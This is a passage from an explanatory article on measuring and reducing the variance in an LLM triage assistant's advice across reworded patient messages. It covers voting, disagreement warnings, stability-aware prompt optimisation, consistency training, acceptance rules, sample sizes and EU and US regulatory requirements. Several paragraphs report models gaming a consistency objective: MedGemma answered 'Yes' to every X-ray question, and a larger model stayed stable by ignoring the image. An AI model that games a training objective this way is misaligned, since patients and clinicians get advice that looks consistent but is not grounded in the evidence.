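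In experiments, voting across reworded prompts makes a model's answers clearly more consistent and, to a lesser extent, more accurate. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), GPT-4o mini labelled texts for social-science research under equivalent prompts. Average agreement rose from 0.71 with a single prompt to nearly 0.9 with a vote across five prompts and 0.95 with a vote across ten, which left little more to gain. According to the paper, voting doesn't necessarily make the labels more correct.

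*Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) measured Llama 3 8B's accuracy on 500 reports about heart-surgery patients. Voting raised accuracy from 85% to 89% and from 70% to 74% for the severity of two valve problems, and left it at 94% for one measure of heart function. The votes came from repeated runs, so the gains reflect reduced sampling variance, and voting across reworded prompts could do better or worse.

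If missing an urgent case does much more harm than an unnecessary examination, the hospital could replace the majority vote with a rule that recommends urgent care whenever at least two of five wordings lead to it. A patient who needs urgent care but gets it on only 40% of wordings would then get it 66% of the time, instead of 32% under a majority vote. This rule also causes more false alarms. If 20% of wordings wrongly send a patient to urgent care, the rule does so 26% of the time.

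### Using disagreement as a warning

The system can also pass a case to a nurse whenever different wordings produce different answers. Suppose it tries five independent wordings of a question that has two possible answers. With model X, the nurse would catch nearly all the errors, but she would have to review the 67% of patients for whom the answers conflict. With model Y, the answers never conflict, so she would see none of the patients it gets wrong.

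Researchers often measure how well low agreement warns of a wrong answer by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer shows more agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect warning gives 1. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) reports about 0.70 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.76 for Llama 3.1 405B when agreement is measured across paraphrases. Agreement across repeated samples did about as well, so it isn't clear that rewording the prompt gives a better warning than rerunning it.

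A model's answers to reworded prompts tend to disagree more on difficult cases. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave open models seven versions of each of 1,000 competition mathematics problems. They compared the disagreement among a model's answers with the number of other models that had failed the problem. The correlations were 0.56 and 0.53 on the two problem sets, against 0.51 on both for a measure based on repeated samples. Among problems the model had answered correctly, the correlation was still 0.49. However, the versions included a Chinese translation and a dialogue, and a reply with no readable answer counted as a disagreement, so some of the signal may come from language or format.

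The errors that matter most for safety are the ones on which all the answers agree. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers per question from Qwen3 8B. On MedQA, all eight agreed on 59% of the questions, and 100 of those 746 unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On the harder MedXpertQA, all eight agreed on 29% of the questions, and 79.0% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On three easier medical tests, including MedQA, agreement had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70 for distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

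These runs all used the same prompt. Eight different wordings would probably expose some of the unanimous errors, but not those caused by mistaken beliefs that the model applies under every wording.

Wang and colleagues tried to catch those errors by searching medical texts for evidence against each unanimous answer and asking the model again. Depending on the test, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of the cases where the unanimous answer was wrong and 3.3% to 5.5% of those where it was right. The difference is useful, but at least 73% of the wrong answers did not change.

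Asking different models may not solve the problem either, because comparing their answers can't reveal an error they share. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied models that simulate how people in different countries answer questions, and found that 58% of the error variance was shared across models. That task is very different from triage, so the percentage may be different there.

An alternative that takes less compute is to ask the model how confident it is. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a DeepSeek model and a Claude Sonnet model judged whether given answers were true. Their confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 and 0.96 respectively, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement among three samples. But rewording the question about confidence moved between 4.0% and 9.1% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8, so the wording could determine whether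 an answer went to a nurse or straight to the patient.

The ranking of these signals also changes with the task. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions and found that agreement between runs correlated slightly more with correctness (0.31) than stated confidence did (0.21). Neither was reliable enough to be the only basis for withholding an answer. A hospital should therefore measure, on its own cases, how many errors a warning catches, how many patients are referred because of it, and how many errors remain among the patients not referred.

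### Choosing prompts for stability

Developers often improve a prompt by trying variations and keeping the most accurate. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, added stability to the target. Their software scores a prompt *P* by

$$J(P)=\lambda_{\text{perf}}F(P)+\lambda_{\text{stab}}S(P)$$

where *F* is accuracy, *S* is minus the flip rate across paraphrases of the prompt, and the two λs are weights. In each round, a language model sees the cases that the current prompt got wrong or answered inconsistently, and proposes new prompts. The software keeps the best one if it improves the score.

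They compared optimising for accuracy alone with giving accuracy and stability equal weight. The three tasks were deciding whether a medical record supports a request, judging whether a model's response was correct, and identifying the type of multiple sclerosis in a doctor's notes. Adding stability lowered the flip rate in eight of nine combinations of task and model. These are some of the results:

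| Task and model | Flip rate: accuracy only → both | Accuracy: accuracy only → both |
|---|---|---|
| Request supported, Llama 4 Maverick | 30.9% → 3.6% | 63.3% → 52.7% |
| Response correct, GPT-OSS-20B | 45.3% → 26.2% | 58.0% → 53.3% |
| Response correct, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.9% → 1.8% | 68.0% → 65.3% |
| Multiple sclerosis type, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.3% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 84.0% |

Averaged over all nine, the flip rate fell from 20.8% to 13.4% and accuracy fell from 71.7% to 68.0%. Accuracy fell in seven of the nine. The method makes prompts more stable, but its formula gives a point of accuracy no more weight than a point of flip rate, which few hospitals would accept. The Llama result is especially suspect because a prompt that makes a model answer yes to nearly everything also has a low flip rate, and an accuracy of 52.7% on a yes-or-no task does little to rule that out.

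Each run used only 50 examples and three paraphrases, and seems to have used the same examples both to choose the prompts and to report the results. So gains on new records could be smaller.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues reworded the instructions, which is useful when several teams edit a shared prompt. To reduce the variance from patients' phrasing, a hospital would have to calculate *S* from rewordings of the patients' messages instead. The hospital could also set a minimum accuracy and pick the most stable prompt above it, which would prevent it from losing too much accuracy in exchange for stability, as happened with Llama.

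### Training the model to answer rewordings alike

The simplest training method adds reworded copies of the training cases, with the same correct answers. *RetiJev* (2026) did this for a small model, with 0.8 billion parameters, that grades eye disease from written notes. Adding one paraphrase per case raised accuracy on paraphrased notes from 83.0% to 99.5%. Accuracy also rose from 78.1% to 97.4% on paraphrases from a language model not used in the training, so the gain wasn't limited to one paraphraser's style. Accuracy on standard notes stayed above 99%. Since the notes had different correct grades, the model couldn't have reached this accuracy by ignoring their content. But language models wrote all the notes, so the test doesn't show how the model would handle notes typed by clinicians.

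Another method penalises the model directly for giving different answers to paraphrases, and it can go badly wrong. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), MedGemma 4B learned to answer "Yes" to every question about every X-ray. This made it perfectly consistent and reduced its accuracy to chance. The researchers then added a second penalty for wrong answers:

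$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{accuracy}}$$

The consistency term measures how far apart the model's yes/no probabilities are for two paraphrases. The accuracy term grows as the probability of the correct answer falls. Training adjusted only a small set of added weights. With λ = 1, training on 500 pairs of questions cut flips on 158 test questions from 23 to 7. Correct answers fell from 133 to 130, which could easily be chance. On X-rays from a Spanish hospital not included in the training, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

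The accuracy term needs reference answers. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes a way to train safety classifiers, which judge whether text is harmful, without reference answers. It combines the classifier's scores for a set of paraphrases into one target, then trains the classifier to score each paraphrase closer to that target. One extreme score can distort a simple average, so the method of combining scores matters. With any method, if the classifier is wrong about most of the paraphrases, the target will probably be wrong too, and training will make the error more consistent.

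Even a model with good accuracy can become more stable by relying less on the evidence. In the *PSF-Med* tests, MedGemma 27B had a flip rate of 9.4% on questions about whether a finding was present, compared with 18.2% for MedGemma 4B. But when Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-ray with a blank grey image, the larger model gave the same answer 85.0% of the time, and the smaller one did so 66.4% of the time. The larger model was probably stable in part because it answered some questions using only the question.

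They also compared two trained versions of MedGemma 4B, one with adjustments to all 34 layers and one with adjustments to five. The first had a lower flip rate on X-rays from a US hospital (3.3% against 4.2%), but its accuracy on the Spanish X-rays was only 40.0%, compared with 82.1% for the second and 59.0% for the original model. A buyer who looked only at the flip rate on the US images would have chosen the version that was much less accurate on the Spanish ones.

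A model can be made to flip less often without becoming less sensitive to the image. The researchers found a pattern in MedGemma 4B's internal activity that varied with how a question was framed, and switched it off. The flip rate fell from 15.6% to 10.8%, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Swapping in another patient's X-ray changed 32.4% of the model's answers, up from 30.8%, so the model had become slightly more responsive to the image. This method requires access to the model's internal calculations, so a hospital that rents a model over the internet can't use it.

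Cases with a changed fact, like the reversed dilemmas of Chandak and colleagues, can show whether a remedy has made the model less sensitive to changes that matter. If Dana adds that she has been short of breath since this morning, her triage level should rise under every wording. Suppose a remedy cuts the flip rate for equivalent rewordings from 15% to 5%, but the new symptom now raises the triage level in only 60% of cases, down from 90%. The hospital should reject that remedy, because the assistant would miss four in ten patients who have become more seriously ill.

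## Deciding whether the remaining variance is acceptable

Some variance will remain after a hospital has tried these remedies. To decide whether the assistant is safe enough to use, the hospital needs to know how often rewording moves a case across the threshold for action, in which direction, and how much harm follows. A single variance figure isn't enough, because a 1-point change in a score can keep someone who needed a doctor at home, while a 10-point change can leave the advice the same.

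### Distance from the threshold

In the worked example with two cases and three wordings, system noise² was 37.33, which is a standard deviation of 6.1 points. Suppose an assistant with that much noise sends patients to urgent care above a fixed score, and the noise follows a bell curve. If a case's average score lies *d* points from the threshold, the chance that one answer to a randomly chosen wording falls on the other side is

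$$P(\text{cross})=\Phi\left(-\frac{d}{6.1}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

| Distance of the average from the threshold | Answers on the other side | Two patients with this case get different decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| 3 points | 31% | 43% |
| 6 points | 16% | 27% |
| 12 points | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| 18 points | 0.2% | 0.3% |

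The same assistant can therefore seem less consistent in one clinic than in another. If 40% of a clinic's patients have average scores 3 points from the threshold and the rest have average scores 12 points away, about 14% of answers fall on the opposite side of the threshold from the patient's average. If only 10% of patients are 3 points away, the figure is about 5%.

The bell curve is least reliable for scores far from the threshold, where a single misread phrase might move a score by 30 points. For those cases, the tester should count how often rewording actually moves the score across the threshold. Counting is also the only option when the assistant returns a triage level without a score.

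Whether a crossing does harm depends on what care the patient needs. Suppose a patient's score averages 3 points below the threshold, and 31% of answers recommend urgent care. If she needs only a routine appointment, those answers send her to urgent care unnecessarily. If she needs urgent care, they are the only correct answers, and the main problem is that the assistant's average score for her is too low. The most worrying flips are the *dangerous* ones, where the assistant recommends enough care under the original wording but too little under an equivalent rewording.

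### Weighing the two kinds of mistake

Suppose two assistants each advise 1,000 patients, of whom 100 need urgent care. Both give every patient the right advice under the original wording, so any advice that changes after one rewording is a mistake.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 5% | 9% |
| Missed urgent cases | 20 | 5 |
| Needless referrals | 30 | 85 |
| Cost if a missed case counts the same as a needless referral | 50 | 90 |
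| Cost if a missed case counts 20 times as much | 430 | 185 |

Assistant A has the lower flip rate but is the worse choice if missed urgent cases count 20 times as much as needless referrals. The hospital doesn't need to agree on the exact weight, *w*, for a missed case. The two assistants' weighted error totals are equal when 20*w* + 30 = 5*w* + 85, so *w* is about 3.7. Anyone who thinks a missed urgent case is at least four times as bad as a needless referral should prefer B.

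Needless referrals still need a weight above zero, or the best assistant would be one that sent everybody to hospital.

The weights also help to set the threshold itself. If the assistant estimates the probability *p* that a patient needs urgent care, sending her is worthwhile when the expected cost of missing her exceeds the expected cost of a needless visit:

$$p\,C_{\text{miss}}>(1-p)\,C_{\text{needless}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p>\frac{C_{\text{needless}}}{C_{\text{needless}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

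With weights of 20 and 1, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%.

That formula assumes accurate probabilities. A hospital that knows its scores are noisy can also lower the threshold to leave a safety margin, which engineers call a guard band. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold by 10 points would cut the chance of missing an urgent patient who averages 3 points above the old threshold from 31% to under 2%. But a patient who doesn't need urgent care and averages 12 points below the old threshold would be sent to urgent care 37% of the time, up from 2.5%. To judge whether that is a good trade, the hospital needs to know how many patients of each kind it sees.

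### How laboratories handle the same problem

Medical laboratories decide in advance how much error a blood test may have. The international standard ISO 5725 divides accuracy into *trueness*, how close the average of many results is to a reference value, and *precision*, how close the results are to one another. In this field, poor trueness is called bias and poor precision is called noise.

Laboratories measure precision under several sets of conditions. To test repeatability, one person measures the same sample again on the same machine within a short time. To test reproducibility, different laboratories measure it with their own staff and machines. A common protocol from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute falls between the two: a laboratory measures each sample twice per run, two runs a day for 20 days, to separate variation within runs from variation between runs and between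 days.

Rerunning an identical prompt tests a model's repeatability, while rewording it is closer to a test of reproducibility, because the tester deliberately changes a condition that shouldn't matter. Laboratories don't treat good repeatability as proof of good reproducibility, and a developer who has only rerun one prompt shouldn't either. Laboratories also test samples near the concentrations at which doctors act, and testers of a triage assistant should likewise include plenty of cases near the boundaries between urgency levels.

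The comparison is weaker in other respects. A laboratory can split one tube of blood and know that both halves are the same, while a language model's tester has to show that two messages state the same facts. An analyser's imprecision also tends to change gradually with concentration, but a model can give steady advice on 50 cases and reverse it on the next when the prompt is reworded. Interference testing is a better comparison for that kind of failure. The laboratory adds something that shouldn't affect the result, such as haemoglobin from burst red cells, and looks for samples in which the result changes.

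### Writing the rule before the test

The hospital should write down what would count as a pass before anyone sees the results. Otherwise it is easy to decide afterwards that 8% is close enough to 5%. Messing cites a re-analysis of studies that used language models to label data, in which someone who chose the model and prompt to get the result they wanted could reverse the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

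An acceptance rule for Dana's assistant could look like this. The numbers are invented, and clinicians would have to set the real ones.

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Population of wordings | Messages in English from adults describing their own symptoms, with every fact on the sheet included |
| Flip rate | The 95% interval for the excess over the retest baseline ends below 5 points |
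| Dangerous flips | Below 1% of cases that need urgent care or more, with 95% confidence |
| All missed urgent cases | Below 3%, whatever the cause |
| Patient groups | The same limits for each group named in advance, such as people writing in a second language |
| Sample size | At least 473 independent urgent cases in each group |

The fourth line is needed because an assistant that misses the same emergency under every wording has no dangerous flips. Each group has its own limits because an average can hide a group that regularly gets worse advice because of how it writes, as Gourabathina and colleagues found for dramatic language.

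A non-significant result isn't enough to pass the flip-rate line. In the earlier example of 100 cases with an excess of 3 points, the upper end of the interval was 11.5 points, above the limit of 5, so the assistant would fail even though the tester couldn't show that rewording had any effect. If the observed excess stayed at 3 points, the tester would need about 1,800 cases to bring the upper end down to 5.

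A hospital that adjusts its prompts or thresholds must use different cases for this than for the final test. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes using the same cases for both as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. The network, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, also recommends agreeing on the research approach before collecting data, and using worst-case statistics when assessing risk.

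### How many cases a rare failure needs

Suppose a tester takes 300 independent urgent cases, sends one rewording of each, and finds no dangerous flips. The true rate could still be about 1%. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$p_{\text{max}}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

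With 60 cases the limit is about 5%, and getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases.

A rule that allows no dangerous flips at all is cheap to run but often fails good assistants. Each row in this table gives the same assurance that the true rate is below 1%:

| Dangerous flips allowed | Urgent cases needed | Passes if the true rate is 0.5% | Passes if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
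| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

If no flips were allowed, an assistant with a true flip rate of 0.1% in each of four patient groups would pass in all four only about 30% of the time. The example rule allows one flip in 473 cases because that raises the chance of passing to about 71%.

The cases must be independent, so 30 cases in ten wordings each don't count as 300. If the tester sends several rewordings of each case, the cautious approach is to count the case as a failure when any rewording produces a dangerous flip.

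Only patients who need urgent care can have a dangerous flip. If they make up a tenth of all patients, a random sample would need about 4,700 people to include 473 of them, so the tester should select urgent cases deliberately and weight the results to estimate overall rates. Clinicians still have to agree on a reference answer for every case, which will probably cost much more than the calls to the model. A small hospital may have to share a test set with others or make a weaker claim, such as that the rate of dangerous flips is probably below 5% because none occurred in 60 cases. That is a respectable result if a nurse then checks the model's advice.

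### What official documents require

Regulators have set no maximum flip rate that a hospital could adopt. In the EU, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state accuracy figures in the instructions for use and make their systems as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people interact with them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, so these requirements could apply to an assistant like Dana's, depending on its intended purpose.

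Those duties don't apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them. Article 15 doesn't mention rewording. It covers inputs that attackers design to make a model fail, which don't include an ordinary patient's phrasing. A provider could reasonably treat wording variance as one of the "inconsistencies", but the article doesn't specify how much is acceptable.

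In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as a medical device. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that gives recommendations to patients counts as a device. Software for clinicians can be exempt only if they can review the basis of each recommendation themselves, which the FDA considers unlikely when a decision is urgent. For exempt software, the guidance recommends giving clinicians a plain-language account of the validation results, so that they can spot groups of patients for whom performance is untested or highly variable. It also recommends telling them what information to enter and how to obtain it. The guidance is not binding, and its main text doesn't mention prompts or rewording.

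Paraphrases do appear in a more tentative document. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as neither draft nor final guidance. The consultancy Innolitics, in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), lists ten things that the paper proposes to test. One covers repeated runs, paraphrases, the order of information and long conversations, and another covers dialects and literacy levels. Developers would fix their acceptance criteria in advance and test the finished product, not just the model inside it. Unnecessary escalation would count as a harm too. The FDA left open how large the samples for clinical studies should be. It had received hundreds of comments by early November, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

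The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices approved, strongly favours this. Monitoring can catch a model that gets worse over time, but it detects wording variance poorly because a patient's record doesn't show what another wording would have produced. To measure that variance, a hospital would have to reword a sample of real messages and send them to the assistant separately.

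The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions, and uses mixed models to estimate the second. It covers tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The method also divides the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. In an example from NIST's announcement, models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, but their answers to each question were more consistent on the task about reading tables than on the one about logical fallacies.

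Neither the announcement nor the report's abstract mentions rewording. If each question appears in only one wording, a tester can't tell whether a model failed because of the phrasing or because the question was hard, and the effect of wording is counted as variance between questions. A tester can separate the two by including several wordings of each question and adding terms for wording to the mixed model.

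### What to report

Someone judging a test of rewordings should be able to find the following in the report:

1. The model's exact version, the company serving it, the dates of the test, and all settings and standing instructions.
2. The population of wordings, how the tester produced them, who checked that they were equivalent, and the log of rejects.
3. The number and source of the cases, how many needed urgent care, and how often the clinicians who set the reference answers disagreed.
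4. The answer format, the scoring method, and the scorer's error rate on a sample marked by hand.
5. The numbers of wordings per case and runs per wording.
6. The flip rate, the retest baseline, and an interval for the difference that treats cases as the independent units.
7. Crossings of each action threshold in each direction, with dangerous flips given as a count out of the number of urgent cases.
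8. Total error and bias.
9. Results for each patient group named in advance, and for cases in which a fact changed and the advice should have changed too.
10. The acceptance rule, the date someone wrote it, and any departures from it.

The tester should also keep all the raw replies. Without them, nobody can rescore the answers later or check whether a surprising flip came from the model or the scoring.

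### When to test again

A new model version calls for a full retest, even if the company describes the update as minor. So does a change to the hospital's instructions, the temperature or reasoning settings, the answer format, or the score at which patients go to urgent care. Opening the service to new users, such as parents asking about a child or people writing in another language, introduces wordings that the earlier test didn't cover.

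In the US, a manufacturer can use a predetermined change control plan to describe the changes it plans to make and how it will test them. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) covers these plans. But the company that supplies the underlying model may change it without involving the manufacturer. Kishore warns that companies update their models without notice, and the international network adds that the same model can have materially different capabilities depending on which provider serves it.

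A hospital can watch for such changes by rerunning a small, fixed set of prompts every night, an approach that Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024. Cases close to an action threshold work best, because a small shift in the model is most likely to show up there. If more recommendations change than the retest baseline would explain, the hospital should rerun the full test and have a nurse check the assistant's advice until the results are available.
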